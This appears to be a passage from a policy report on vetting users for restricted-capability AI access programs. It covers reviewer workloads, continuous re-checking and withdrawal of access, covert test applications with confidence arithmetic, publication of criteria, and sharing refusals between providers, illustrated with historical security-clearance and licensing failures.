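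As with the checks at entry, most flags will be false because so few users are malicious. If two of the 1,000 users are misusing their access and each causes one flag a week, each of the four reviewers will see about one real case every two weeks, among 150 flags. People who dismiss nearly everything they review tend to start doing it too quickly, so a second reviewer should recheck a random sample of dismissed flags.

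A program with too few reviewers can also lose evidence. With only two, it falls behind by 35 hours of work a week. After 12 weeks the backlog is 420 hours, and a new flag waits seven weeks for review. If the program deletes ordinary requests after 30 days, the reviewer would still have the flagged conversation but not the ordinary requests around it, which might have explained it.

A developer that can't hire enough reviewers to keep up with its flags should admit new users more slowly. Raising the threshold until the existing staff can keep up would clear the backlog without making anyone safer, and it is close to what TD Bank did by holding its budget flat.

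## Re-checking approved people and withdrawing access

Monitoring shows a developer what an approved user asks the model to do, but not that a tester has left Fernhollow, that the firm has a new owner, or that someone with access is in serious trouble. To learn of such changes, the developer has to re-check people it has already approved.

Governments have spent decades re-checking people who hold security clearances and withdrawing access from some of them, and official inquiries have described the failures in detail. In most of those failures, somebody noticed the warning sign, but the people who could withdraw access didn't act on it.

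### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked on Soviet operations, began selling secrets to the KGB in the spring of 1985. The CIA soon lost nearly all its Soviet sources, many of whom the Soviet authorities executed. The FBI didn't arrest Ames until February 1994.

The CIA was supposed to repeat its polygraph tests every five years, but it had fallen behind, and when it tested Ames in May 1986, his last test had been almost ten years earlier. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 1994 report, Ames later said he might not have started spying if he had known a test was coming the next year. So the backlog may have removed a deterrent as well as a chance to catch him.

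In the 1986 test, Ames reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He said his job made him sensitive to the subject, and the examiner passed him. The FBI reviewed the charts in 1993 and concluded that nobody had resolved that reaction. It also saw signs of deception on another question. The polygraph is a poor screening test, as the 2003 study found, but the CIA also failed to follow up on Ames's reaction.

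Ames then spent three years in Rome, where one colleague thought his spending was "blatantly excessive". The security officer there raised the spending with the senior CIA officer, but Ames had let people believe that his wife's family was rich. A subordinate searched the office database and concluded that Ames wasn't reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official, but didn't tell any senior manager. Ames's personnel and security files didn't mention his spending.

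Back in Washington in 1989, Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and a colleague reported his sudden wealth. The CIA Inspector General found that the inquiry into his finances depended on a single officer, who had other work, and that it stalled for almost a year. In 1991 a security investigator's thorough background check raised questions about his spending, but the polygraph examiners never received the findings, and Ames passed again that April. Both examiners said the information could have significantly changed how they tested him.

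In August 1992, investigators matched CIA officer Aldrich Ames's bank deposits to the dates of his meetings with a Soviet official. The Inspector General concluded that failing to staff the financial inquiry had by itself delayed his identification by at least two years. The financial evidence might not have been enough to convict him, though. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy* (1994) reports that a former Communist intelligence officer gave the FBI information that let it focus on Ames in May 1993.

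An AI developer's knowledge of a customer could easily end up divided in the same way. The identity vendor might know about a failed face match, the monitoring team might know about three flags, and the account manager might have heard that the customer is up for sale. Whoever reviews the account should see all of this in one file and have the authority to suspend access.

### The contractor that allegedly skipped its reviews

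A re-check is also useless if nobody does it properly. USIS was the largest contractor that did background investigations for the US government. Blake Percival, a former executive, sued it in 2011 under a law that lets whistleblowers bring fraud cases on the government's behalf. The Justice Department joined the case in 2013.

The government alleged that USIS submitted at least 665,000 incomplete investigations, about 40% of its workload, between March 2008 and September 2012, according to POGO's *DOJ Sues Firm That Screened Edward Snowden and Navy Yard Shooter*. USIS was supposed to review each investigation for quality before submitting it, but staff allegedly released cases as complete when some of the reports in them had not been reviewed. They called this "dumping" or "flushing".

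The Washington Times (2014) reported that the Office of Personnel Management, which was responsible for overseeing the work, paid USIS $11.7 million in performance awards from 2008 to 2010. Citing the government's filing, the Center for Public Integrity reported that USIS allegedly cut back on dumping when audits were due, and that the government was also paying it to review other contractors' investigations.

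In 2015 USIS and its parent company settled by giving up at least $30 million that they said the government owed them, according to the Justice Department. They didn't admit guilt (Washington Technology, *$30M settlement brings close to USIS saga*, 2015), and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

A developer that pays a vendor for each completed check creates the same temptation. The developer should pick finished cases at random, without warning, and have an auditor from outside the vendor redo them. If the vendor recorded a call to an employer, the auditor can ask the employer whether anyone called.

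### Warnings that nobody passed on

On September 16, 2013, Aaron Alexis, a Navy contractor with a Secret clearance, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Fox News' *Feds accuse background check contractor of fraud* points out that USIS did his background check in 2007, before the alleged dumping began. Seattle police had arrested Alexis in 2004 for shooting out a car's tires, but the investigators didn't obtain the police report, and their own report mentioned the deflated tires but not the gun.

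The last chance to act came five weeks before the shooting, when Alexis told police in Rhode Island that people were following him and using a microwave machine to send vibrations into his body. His employer, a subcontractor called The Experts, withdrew his access to classified work, then restored it two days later. The Navy's investigation found that the company's managers had decided not to tell the Navy about their concerns. It concluded that Alexis would have lost his access if they had reported what they knew and the Navy had handled the report properly.

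Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. Supervisors had seen him taking notes on classified intelligence and told him to stop looking at material he didn't need, but he carried on. In December 2023 the Air Force's inspector general reported that some members of his unit had a fairly complete picture of what he was doing and deliberately didn't report all of it. If any of them had come forward, the leaks would probably have ended months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and a judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

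Both men's colleagues could see the problem long before it could show up in any database. An approved organization therefore needs to know whom to tell, and its staff need a way to tell the developer directly if their managers won't.

### Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins spent decades working with anthrax at an Army laboratory. The FBI concluded that he alone had mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared charges, so no jury heard the evidence.

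A panel made up largely of psychiatrists later studied Ivins's sealed medical records with a court's permission. Its 2011 report found that he had a long history of mental illness that would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance if the Army had known about it. The Army could have obtained medical records showing this history, but nobody followed it up. The panel also thought the records supported the case against him.

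The scientific evidence against Ivins is weaker than the FBI first suggested. The FBI traced the spores genetically to a flask he kept, but other people had access to it too. In 2011 the National Research Council found the genetic evidence consistent with that flask but said science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. In 2014 government auditors criticized how the FBI had validated its genetic tests.

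The panel knew what the FBI had accused Ivins of, which makes it easier to see danger in an old medical file. But its criticism of the screening doesn't depend on his guilt, because the Army had approved him for work with anthrax without reading records it was entitled to see.

### Continuous vetting

Until recently, the US government reinvestigated people with clearances every five or ten years. Someone who ran into trouble in the second year could go unnoticed for years, as Alexis did. In 2018 the government launched Trusted Workforce 2.0, which replaces reinvestigations with continuous vetting.

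The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work. Its automated checks search criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records at any time while a person is eligible, according to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*. When a check produces an alert, staff decide whether it is valid and worth investigating. They may then help the person fix the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

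The sources also include foreign travel and credit reports, according to Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*. The article describes an alert linked to suspected terrorists that led to the arrest of a person whose next scheduled reinvestigation was eight years away.

The FBI's Rap Back service reports arrests in real time, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA is Expanding Rap Back Enrollment Population*. Acting on alerts takes longer. Jamison (2026) reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that the Department of Homeland Security took an average of 13 days to review each of more than 500,000 alerts in one recent quarter, and classed 92% of them as low-risk.

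Government auditors have found slow progress. In a survey for GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), about 51% of agencies said the reform had improved their ability to manage risk when bringing in new people, but only an estimated 22% of contractors agreed. GAO also found that DCSA wasn't yet vetting everyone it had enrolled. In February 2026, Czyz told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that alerts had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 by mid-2025. The new computer system, due in 2019, was still unfinished, and full reform had slipped from 2026 to 2028.

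At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. By then the government had enrolled 78% of its vetted workforce in continuous vetting, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which runs the reform, rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor". A backlog was building up in the new check as the old one ended. The number of alerts waiting for a fuller investigation tripled that quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

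Continuous vetting would have had a fair chance of flagging a $540,000 cash purchase. It would have been much less help with Teixeira, because the warning signs were behavior his supervisors saw at work. Before his leaks, the Pentagon had announced that all its clearance holders were enrolled in continuous vetting.

### Events that should trigger a fresh check

An AI developer can't search police or terrorism databases, and for most tiers it doesn't need to. The most important changes are to the user's job, the firm and the account, and the developer can learn about nearly all of them in simpler ways.

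| Event | How the developer can find out | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The user changes employer | The organization confirms its list of users each month | Close the seat; the new employer applies if it needs one |
| The firm changes owner | Alerts from the company register | Check the new owners; add no users until finished |
| A certificate or accreditation lapses | The expiry date recorded at approval | Send a reminder, then move the firm to a lower tier |
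| The work changes | Monitoring against the declared purpose | Ask why, then update the record or suspend access |
| Required account security is off | An automatic check | Pause access until the user fixes it |

OpenAI's biology program also requires customers to report any material change to what they said in their application, but customers with something to hide have a reason not to. Ames admitted that he deliberately made his reports of Soviet contacts late and incomplete, because full ones might have exposed him. Official registers don't depend on the customer's honesty. If Fernhollow had changed its directors four months after approval instead of four months before applying, the developer could have learned of it within days through an alert from the register.

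Some changes still won't set off any trigger, so each approval also needs an expiry date. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish one for its cyber program. The US government hasn't completely given up fixed dates, and still requires contractors with clearances to complete a questionnaire every five years, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* (2026).

But expiry dates work poorly without triggers. Suppose a program has 1,000 users, of whom 150 change jobs each year. If the developer learns of these moves only when one-year approvals expire, each departure goes unnoticed for six months on average, and about 75 former employees still have access at any time. If organizations confirm their user lists every month, the number falls to about six.

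It seems reasonable for approval to last a year in a lower tier and six months in the highest, which has few users to check. Access should stop on the expiry date unless someone renews it. If the CIA had applied that rule, Ames would have lost his access in the early 1980s until somebody tested him. But if a customer applies for renewal on time, the developer should extend access for a few weeks while it finishes the review, so that a slow review doesn't cut off a hospital's security team in the middle of an attack.

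### Withdrawing part or all of the access

OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend or end access, ask for more documents or add conditions. Anthropic can narrow access as well as withdraw it. Steps short of ending access are useful because a reviewer whose only option is to remove a customer will hesitate to act on weak evidence.

The response should depend on what the developer knows. If a firm's accreditation lapses, the developer should move the firm to a lower tier until it renews. An unexplained change in a user's activity justifies suspending that user for a day or two while a reviewer makes some calls. If the developer establishes that a user deliberately misused the model, it should remove that person from all its programs and check everyone else at the firm.

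A developer also has to withdraw access everywhere it works. Anthropic lets an applicant link up to ten Google Cloud projects or AWS accounts, and people may also reach the model through other companies' platforms. OpenAI says changes to a project's access settings can take about 15 minutes to apply, and it advises customers to test new access by sending a real request. After withdrawing access, a developer should run a similar test on each platform, sending a request that the model should answer only for approved users and confirming that it refuses.

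The Experts went wrong in restoring access. The person who restores access should record what has changed since it was withdrawn, and a second person should agree. An organization that suspends one of its own users should tell the developer when it does so and when it lets the user back in.

Some lapses need less scrutiny before access is restored. A Daybreak user who loses approval because their security settings lapsed has to fix them, repeat the identity check and apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Reopening the whole decision seems excessive if the check confirms that it's the same person and nothing else has changed.

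A lapsed subscription is even weaker evidence of a problem. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* (2026), one user described losing access in July only because their paid plan had lapsed. The user subscribed again and submitted the same identity documents but couldn't get back in. The developer could suspend the approval for, say, 90 days and restore it if the user resubscribes in that time.

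### The Daybreak Blue reverification

The developer may also discover that its own check was faulty. Around August 19, 2026, some individual users lost their Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI blamed a technical issue, apologized, and asked them by email to verify again under its current requirements.

Several users described what happened next in another forum thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. Some said they had lost access before receiving any notice. Others followed the emailed instructions and were rejected, and one said they were locked out of the process after three attempts. Another, who had used Blue for more than a month, said support staff confirmed the technical issue and recommended reapplying, but could not restore the old approval or change the new refusal.

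The thread can't show how often the process failed, because people who got their access back easily had little reason to post. It also can't show whether the refusals were mistakes, because if the original fault had let in people who didn't qualify, a working check should refuse some of them. OpenAI could find out how many refusals were mistakes by having staff review a sample of users who passed the first check and failed the second.

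OpenAI was right to recheck these doubtful approvals. But Blue unlocked very little on at least some models, so OpenAI could probably have given users a week's notice and let them keep access while they verified again. At a tier that provides working exploits, the developer should suspend access first and explain immediately. In either case, the developer shouldn't count failed attempts against people who are reapplying because of its own error, and a person should review each refusal.

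Government systems have similar faults. In January 2026 DCSA announced that it had corrected records that wrongly showed people as no longer enrolled in continuous vetting. Such an error could leave an approved person unmonitored, and the people affected would have no reason to complain. A developer should therefore regularly compare its list of approved users with the list its re-checking system covers.

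### How far to look into people's lives

Continuous vetting goes much further than monitoring what someone does with a model. Its categories include a person's finances, foreign associations and "interpersonal engagements", according to *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*. People must consent to this to hold a security clearance, but it would be a lot to ask of a freelance bug hunter who only wants a model to refuse fewer requests.

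It would also cast suspicion mostly on innocent people. The CIA Inspector General's report noted that alcohol abuse can't predict espionage, because far more people drink too much than spy. The same is true of debt. Suppose 100 of a program's 1,000 users have serious debts, two of the 1,000 will misuse their access, and serious debt makes misuse five times as likely. Investigating all 100 would turn up fewer than one future offender on average, and most of the misuse would come from the other 900 users.

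Alerts that lead to no finding of wrongdoing also harm the people they flag. Jamison reported that LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, said unresolved alerts had kept some employees with security clearances from moving into new positions. A developer that suspends a user should set a deadline for its decision and tell the user what information it needs from them.

Health is the hardest case. Alexis and Ivins both showed signs of serious illness, but if people could lose access for seeing a psychiatrist, some would avoid getting help, which would make everyone less safe. An AI company also shouldn't read its customers' medical records. The employer is much better placed to notice that a colleague is unwell and to respond kindly. It should be able to suspend that person's access without giving the developer a reason, and the developer should treat the suspension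 as routine and never hold it against the user.

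## Testing the program with covert applications and tracking it over time

If a program runs for a year without catching a bad applicant, it may have had none or it may have approved them all, and its records would look much the same either way. The developer can test whether the checks work by using covert test applications, in which an authorized tester applies under a false identity or pretext. Because the tester knows the application should fail, the developer can count every approval as a false admission.

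Government investigators and academic researchers have tested comparable systems in this way, with mostly poor results.

### Three tests of radioactive-material licensing

Hospitals treat cancer with radioactive material, and construction companies use small amounts of it in moisture gauges. Terrorists could put it in a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter it. Buyers in the United States therefore need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over licensing. Regulators sort quantities into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. A category 3 quantity is enough to injure someone permanently.

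The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested this system three times using fake companies. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, described the first test to a Senate subcommittee. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) and *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) cover the other two.

| Test | What investigators sought | What they obtained | What regulators did next | What still failed |
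|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | One license from NRC and one from a state | The NRC license, and offers from two sellers | NRC paused licensing and tightened its screening | Sellers didn't have to check a license with the regulator |
| 2016 | Three licenses for category 3 material | One license, and commitments from sellers that added up to category 2 | Training, then compulsory visits to unknown applicants | The same |
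| 2022 | Three purchases with forged licenses | Two category 3 shipments | Reminders to license holders, and a draft rule that NRC dropped in 2024 | The same |

In 2007, the NRC's guidance listed 12 ways for examiners to screen a new applicant, such as looking the company up online. Examiners could skip all 12 if they saw no reason for suspicion, but they were unlikely to find a reason without doing any of them. The investigators received their license about four weeks after applying. During the review, the examiner asked the company to certify that it would return its machines to its office between jobs. The investigators certified this even though the company had no office.

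GAO sent an almost identical application to the state. The examiner said she would visit before granting a license, as the state always did, and GAO withdrew the application. NRC then promised to visit every new applicant or have them come in for a meeting. NRC (2007) also argued that a bomb made from these devices would expose people to about as much radiation as a CAT scan, which may be true but is irrelevant to whether the check worked.

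By 2016, GAO expected regulators to visit, so it leased vacant space for each of three companies but didn't furnish it to look like a business. Two regulators looked closely at the premises and didn't grant a license. The third regulator's reviewer also visited, but accepted the company's assurances and handed over the license at the end of the visit. According to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, the state later found that its reviewer hadn't followed all of its procedures. An access program could guard against this by not letting the person who makes a visit or call approve the applicant on the spot.

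In the 2022 test, GAO bypassed the regulators and presented forged licenses to sellers. Two sellers shipped the orders. A third order failed because someone recognized the license as fraudulent, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

A call from the seller to the regulator would probably have exposed the forged or altered license in all three tests. GAO recommended requiring that check in 2016. NRC's staff advised against it in 2017, and NRC began work on a rule only in December 2021. In March 2024 the commissioners split 2–2 on the draft rule, and NRC ended the effort with a notice in the Federal Register (2024). GAO found that NRC had taken no further action by March 2026, although it was planning to test security features for the licenses. In May 2026, NRC (2026) proposed to streamline licensing for common medical and industrial uses. If it does, another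 covert test would show whether the faster process still catches fake companies.

Nineteen years after the first test, the regulators have improved their own check but still don't require sellers to make one. Before running a covert test, an AI developer should decide who will fix whatever fails, by what date, and when the testers will try again.

### The gene-synthesis test

Companies that make DNA to order often screen orders for dangerous sequences, but US law hasn't required it. *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (Esvelt, 2024), testimony to a Senate committee, describes an MIT team's test of 38 suppliers. With the FBI's approval, the team ordered pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, and 36 of the suppliers shipped them. A check on the customer would have found no laboratory and no connection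 to influenza research.

Two years later, the team reported in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) that only one of the 36 suppliers had asked for evidence that a third party had authorized the work. It asked because it had detected DNA for ricin, a poison the team was also using in the test, and it shipped the influenza pieces without comment.

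Several weeks after law enforcement was due to have spoken to the suppliers, the team ordered again from eight American firms outside the industry's screening consortium. All eight shipped without verifying the customer's identity. A private warning evidently wasn't enough to change their practices.

This account of the industry's objections comes mainly from the researchers, who favor regulation. Several consortium members told the researchers they had detected the sequences and shipped them anyway, because each piece was legal and harmless by itself. The members also said they can't see what a customer orders from other firms, and that asking for authorization would drive customers to less careful competitors. Esvelt told the Senate that nobody tells the companies which researchers and projects are legitimate, and that the companies' trade group has asked Congress to regulate them.

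These are reasonable objections to blaming individual firms, but they don't change the main result that the customer got the DNA. They do limit what the test can explain, because Edison and colleagues couldn't tell how many suppliers missed the sequences and how many recognized them and shipped anyway. A developer that tests its own program can check the file afterward to see what the reviewer noticed.

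Edison and colleagues want the law to cover pieces of sequences as well as whole ones, and to require regular covert testing. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that letting companies attest to their own compliance left dangerous gaps. It also calls for testing how suppliers check both sequences and customers, and the customer checks are the part most relevant to an access program.

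### Running covert tests on an access program

It is unclear whether any AI company has reported covert tests of its own vetting. Developers often describe attempts to break their models' safeguards, but those tests measure what a model will do for a user and don't check whether the vetting approves the wrong people. A regulator or business partner that relies on a developer's approvals could ask how many covert applications the developer ran in the past year, who designed them and how many succeeded.

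The published tests show how to run a covert test without causing harm. GAO refused each shipment at the door, so the material never left the control of the seller or shipper. It also abandoned a separate test of customs checks because of its own safety and security concerns. An AI developer can control a test more easily by setting up the test account so that approval gives it no restricted capabilities.

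A senior executive and a lawyer should authorize each round in writing. The reviewers shouldn't know about the test, but managers at any outside identity vendor have to agree to it, because the tester will be sending the vendor false information. Tests should involve only people and organizations that have consented. If a tester uses a real hospital's name without its knowledge, the hospital may come under suspicion.

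Each test application should have one planned defect that a particular check ought to catch, and the tester should record the defect before applying. Otherwise the developer may count a refusal for an unrelated reason as a success. Suppose reviewers refuse all 20 test applications, but 12 of them only because a form is missing. Then only eight applications tested the check that the developer wanted to measure.

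The developer also needs some honest applications for comparison, since reviewers who refused everyone would catch every false application. It could ask qualified people who haven't applied before to apply with genuine evidence, without telling the reviewers.

Someone outside the vetting team should design the tests, since people tend to test for the problems they already look for. The developer can also test its monitoring by planting a few invented cases among the flags that reviewers read each month. Real cases are rare, so the planted ones also give reviewers practice.

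### What a clean result proves

If reviewers refuse all 20 false applications for the right reasons, the checks might still let in about one in seven applications like them. Suppose the true false-admission rate is *p*. The chance that all 20 fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 20 times. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 13.9%:

(1 − 0.139)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the true approval rate for covert applications were above 14%, 20 refusals in a row would occur less than 5% of the time, so 14% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. When all the applications are refused, dividing 3 by the number of tests closely approximates this limit for more than about 20 tests.

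| False applications, all refused | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Few developers could run 299 realistic tests of a tier with a few hundred applicants, but they can pool results across quarters. Twenty tests a quarter make 80 in a year, and if all 80 fail to gain access, the limit drops to about 3.7%. Pooling works only if the checks stayed the same all year.

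A single approval is more informative because it proves that the failure can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens. GAO got one license from three applications in 2016, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between 1% and 91%.

Small numbers also make trends hard to read. If testers get one of 20 applications approved in one quarter and three of 20 in the next, the program may look as if it is getting worse. But if the four approvals were spread at random among the 40 applications, the two quarters would differ by at least two approvals about 60% of the time. The developer should fix all four failures but not treat the difference as evidence of a trend.

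A larger sample doesn't make the tests representative of real applicants. A 14% limit applies only to the kinds of false application that the testers sent. If none of them resembled a well-funded front company with real clients, the result doesn't measure how well the program would detect one. The developer should therefore report results separately for each kind of test.

Similar arithmetic applies to auditing accounts after approval. If a developer audits a random 5% of accounts every month, the chance that a given account is never picked in a year is 0.95¹², or 54%, so it has a 46% chance of being audited at least once. Multiplying 5% by 12 gives 60%, which is too high because some accounts are picked more than once.

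The developer could reach 60% by leaving out accounts it has already audited. Their owners would then know they were safe from another audit until the next cycle, so it is better to keep every account in the draw.

The 46% figure overstates the chance of catching misuse. If the misuse lasts only three months, the audits have a 14% chance of reaching the account in time. If it lasts all year but auditors notice only half of the misuse they examine, the chance of catching it is about 26%. The developer would have to audit about 17.5% of accounts each month to have a 90% chance of reaching a given account within a year. That is a lot of work for a tier with thousands of users, but the highest tier is usually small enough for the developer to audit everyone in it each quarter.

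### How applicants adapt to the criteria

A planned visit stopped GAO's investigators in 2007, so they leased premises for the next test. For the 2022 test, they stopped applying for licenses. Real offenders can also change their approach, so a criterion that works well in its first year may be useless by its third.

*Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters, models this problem mathematically as a game between two players. One player announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other sees the rule and can change how they appear, at a cost, and does so if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. The first player should therefore choose the rule that will be most accurate after people respond to it, which may differ from the rule that best fits past applicants. The paper shows that a computer can efficiently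 find a rule close to the best one for some kinds of cost, but that the problem is intractable in general.

An access program can use the basic idea without the algorithms. For example, suppose a program judges security firms by whether they have a website that describes their work and whether a client confirms, when the reviewer calls, that the firm recently tested the client's systems. Suppose also that faking a convincing website costs $200, faking a convincing client costs $30,000, and access is worth $5,000 to a dishonest applicant.

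| Who meets the criterion | Website | Client's confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest firms, before publication | 90% | 80% |
| Dishonest firms, before publication | 20% | 5% |
| Honest firms, after publication | 100% | 90% |
| Dishonest firms, after publication | 100% | 5% |

Before the developer publishes its criteria, a website and a client's confirmation both help the reviewer identify honest firms. An honest firm is 4.5 times as likely as a dishonest one to have the website, and 16 times as likely to have the client's confirmation. After publication, every firm has a website, so the reviewer can no longer use it to distinguish between them. The client's confirmation becomes slightly more useful, because more of the honest firms know to arrange it and dishonest firms still find it too expensive.

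A criterion that is hard to fake should be easy for an honest applicant to meet. For example, a firm that really tests hospitals only has to tell its client to expect a call. A certification that costs everyone $30,000 would deter dishonest applicants just as well but would also exclude small honest firms.

The developer can watch for applicants adapting to its criteria by recording the share who meet each one. If the share with a particular kind of evidence jumps from 60% to 95% soon after the developer publishes the criteria, honest applicants may have become better prepared, or the evidence may have become easy to buy. A few covert applications aimed at that criterion would help show which.

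### Whether to publish the criteria

After the 2007 test, NRC set up an independent panel to review its licensing. The panel thought published guidance had greatly helped the investigators. Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008) reports the panel's finding that GAO could gather everything it needed for a credible application and knew every step NRC would take. The panel recommended removing information that would help a malicious applicant. According to NRC (2008), it also wanted NRC to stop presuming that new applicants were honest, to visit them, and to check the backgrounds of key staff.

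But the panel acknowledged that the guidance was meant to help hospitals, universities and industrial firms, which make up most applicants. Without it, honest applicants have to guess what evidence to send, and some will guess wrong. Established firms can hire somebody who knows the process, but new ones often can't. The criteria also tend not to stay secret, because former reviewers know them and a persistent applicant can learn them from repeated refusals.

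Secret criteria also prevent outsiders from judging whether the choices are fair. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) makes this complaint about the federal process that gave roughly 100 organizations access to restricted models in the summer of 2026 without published eligibility criteria. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have for decades published their thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

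An access program could similarly publish what each tier requires, which evidence it accepts and that reviewers may verify any claim. It would keep private which claims reviewers will verify in a particular case, what they will ask and what score triggers an automated warning. The panel's complaint was partly about the kind of information the program would keep private, since GAO had known what the examiner would do as well as what the license required.

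Choosing at random which claims to verify lets reviewers catch more dishonest applicants in the same amount of time. Suppose an application contains ten claims, two of them false, and a reviewer has time to verify three. If the reviewer always verifies the same three, a dishonest applicant who knows this will make sure those three are true and will always pass. If software picks three at random, the reviewer has a 53% chance of checking at least one false claim. Software should pick the claims because a busy reviewer will tend to choose the ones that are easiest to confirm.

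Reviewers should always verify the most important claims and check a random selection of the rest. If an applicant claims to work for a penetration-testing firm, for example, the reviewer should always confirm that the firm approved the application. Site visits are useful even when applicants expect them. In the 2016 test, GAO knew to expect a visit, but two of the three companies still failed because their offices were empty.

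### What to measure and publish each quarter

De Mooy asks the government for yearly statistics on how many models it reviews, how long each review takes and how it ends. An access program handles far more cases and could report every quarter. Some figures would help attackers, so the program should show those only to an outside auditor.

| Measure | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| Applications, approvals and refusals in each tier, with the median and longest wait | The public |
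| Approvals and refusals that a second reviewer would have decided differently, from random samples | The public |
| False applications sent and approved over the past four quarters | The public, once the developer has fixed the failures |
| Results for each kind of false application | The auditor |
| Accounts audited, and how many had the wrong person using them | The public |
| Time from a report of stolen access to suspension | The public |
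| Share of restricted requests that monitoring covered | The auditor |
| Planted cases that reviewers missed, and the age of the oldest unread flag | The auditor |
| Share of applicants who met each criterion | The auditor |

The developer should report every rate with the number of cases behind it, because zero false admissions in 300 tests is much stronger evidence than zero in three. If the highest tier has only a handful of customers, the developer can combine its figures with those of the tier below so that nobody can work out which company lost access.

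The developer should also say when it changed a check or a definition. If it starts counting abandoned applications as refusals, the refusal rate will rise even though nothing has changed for applicants.

Staff will adapt to these measures much as applicants adapt to criteria. Reviewers will make fewer calls if managers reward short waits, and will refuse anyone unusual if managers reward few false admissions. Publishing the wait alongside false admissions and false refusals makes this easier to spot, because when one figure suddenly improves, another will usually get worse. The auditor, not the vetting team, should choose which decisions the second reviewer examines, and only after the quarter has ended.

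## Sharing refusals between providers and the role of law

Suppose the developer had refused Fernhollow after its hospital reference failed verification. Fernhollow could apply to another AI company the next day with the same reference, and that company's reviewer might not call the hospital. A cap on attempts wouldn't help, because each company counts only the applications it receives. If a malicious applicant has an independent 20% chance of passing each company's checks, applying to four companies gives them a 59% chance of being approved by at least one.

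Companies would probably do more harm than good by sharing the names of everyone they refuse, though that would be the simplest remedy. Only 8 of the roughly 508 refusals in the invented program were correct, so a company that relied on such a list would mostly repeat the first company's mistakes.

Companies should share findings rather than refusals. For example, they could report that an applicant forged a client reference or used an approved account to attack someone. They don't need to report that they refused a firm only because it was too new, since the next company can check the firm's age itself.

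### How US banks share suspicions

Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets banks warn one another about suspicious customers. Participation is voluntary, but before sharing anything, a bank must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, and check that the other bank has registered too. According to FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020), the sender needs only "a reasonable basis to believe" that the information relates to possible money laundering or terrorism. The recipient must keep the information secure and may use it only for a few purposes, such as deciding whether to open an account. A bank that follows the rules gets a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability for sharing.

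Banks can also share information about people they have turned away, because the 2020 rules cover attempted transactions as well as completed ones. FinCEN updated its guidance in June 2026, and McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* explains that a bank may share information even if it has no reason to think the person is the recipient's customer. A bank can therefore warn other banks before the person reaches them.

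The update also explicitly covers suspected fraud and lists what banks may exchange, including IP addresses and device identification numbers, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*. Similar data would help an access program, since someone who applies under three names may use the same laptop each time.

The safe harbor offers limited protection. Daniel Stipano, a former bank regulator, told American Banker that the law covers money laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud itself, and that no court has tested the safe harbor. Customers can still sue if they think a bank wrongly disclosed their information. Banks also can't share a suspicious activity report or reveal that one exists.

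The worst feature of the statute to copy would be its protection for banks that share information about a customer without telling that customer. Someone who loses an account because of a mistaken tip may never learn that there was a tip.

AI companies can't use section 314(b) themselves because it covers only financial institutions, a category that includes casinos and jewel dealers. FinCEN lets banks form a sharing association by contract and have an outside compliance firm run it, and AI companies could copy that structure. But their contract wouldn't stop an applicant who never signed it from suing them.

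### What a shared exclusion list would need

Feldman and colleagues propose a shared registry for biological AI platforms. When one platform revokes a user's or an institution's access for misuse, it would add the name to the registry, where other platforms could see it. An institution that lost the trust of the major platforms would then lose access to most hosted biological AI, so institutions would have a strong reason to supervise their researchers.

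Sharing refusals also means that one mistake could shut a researcher out everywhere. Suppose a visiting student borrows a virologist's login and asks for something alarming. The platform blames the virologist, revokes the account and adds the virologist to the registry, and three other platforms then refuse access too. If the platform lists the whole institute, everyone who works there also loses access. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each platform, which is reasonable for a platform's own decisions. But with a shared list, the virologist might have to win four appeals, three of them at companies that never saw the evidence.

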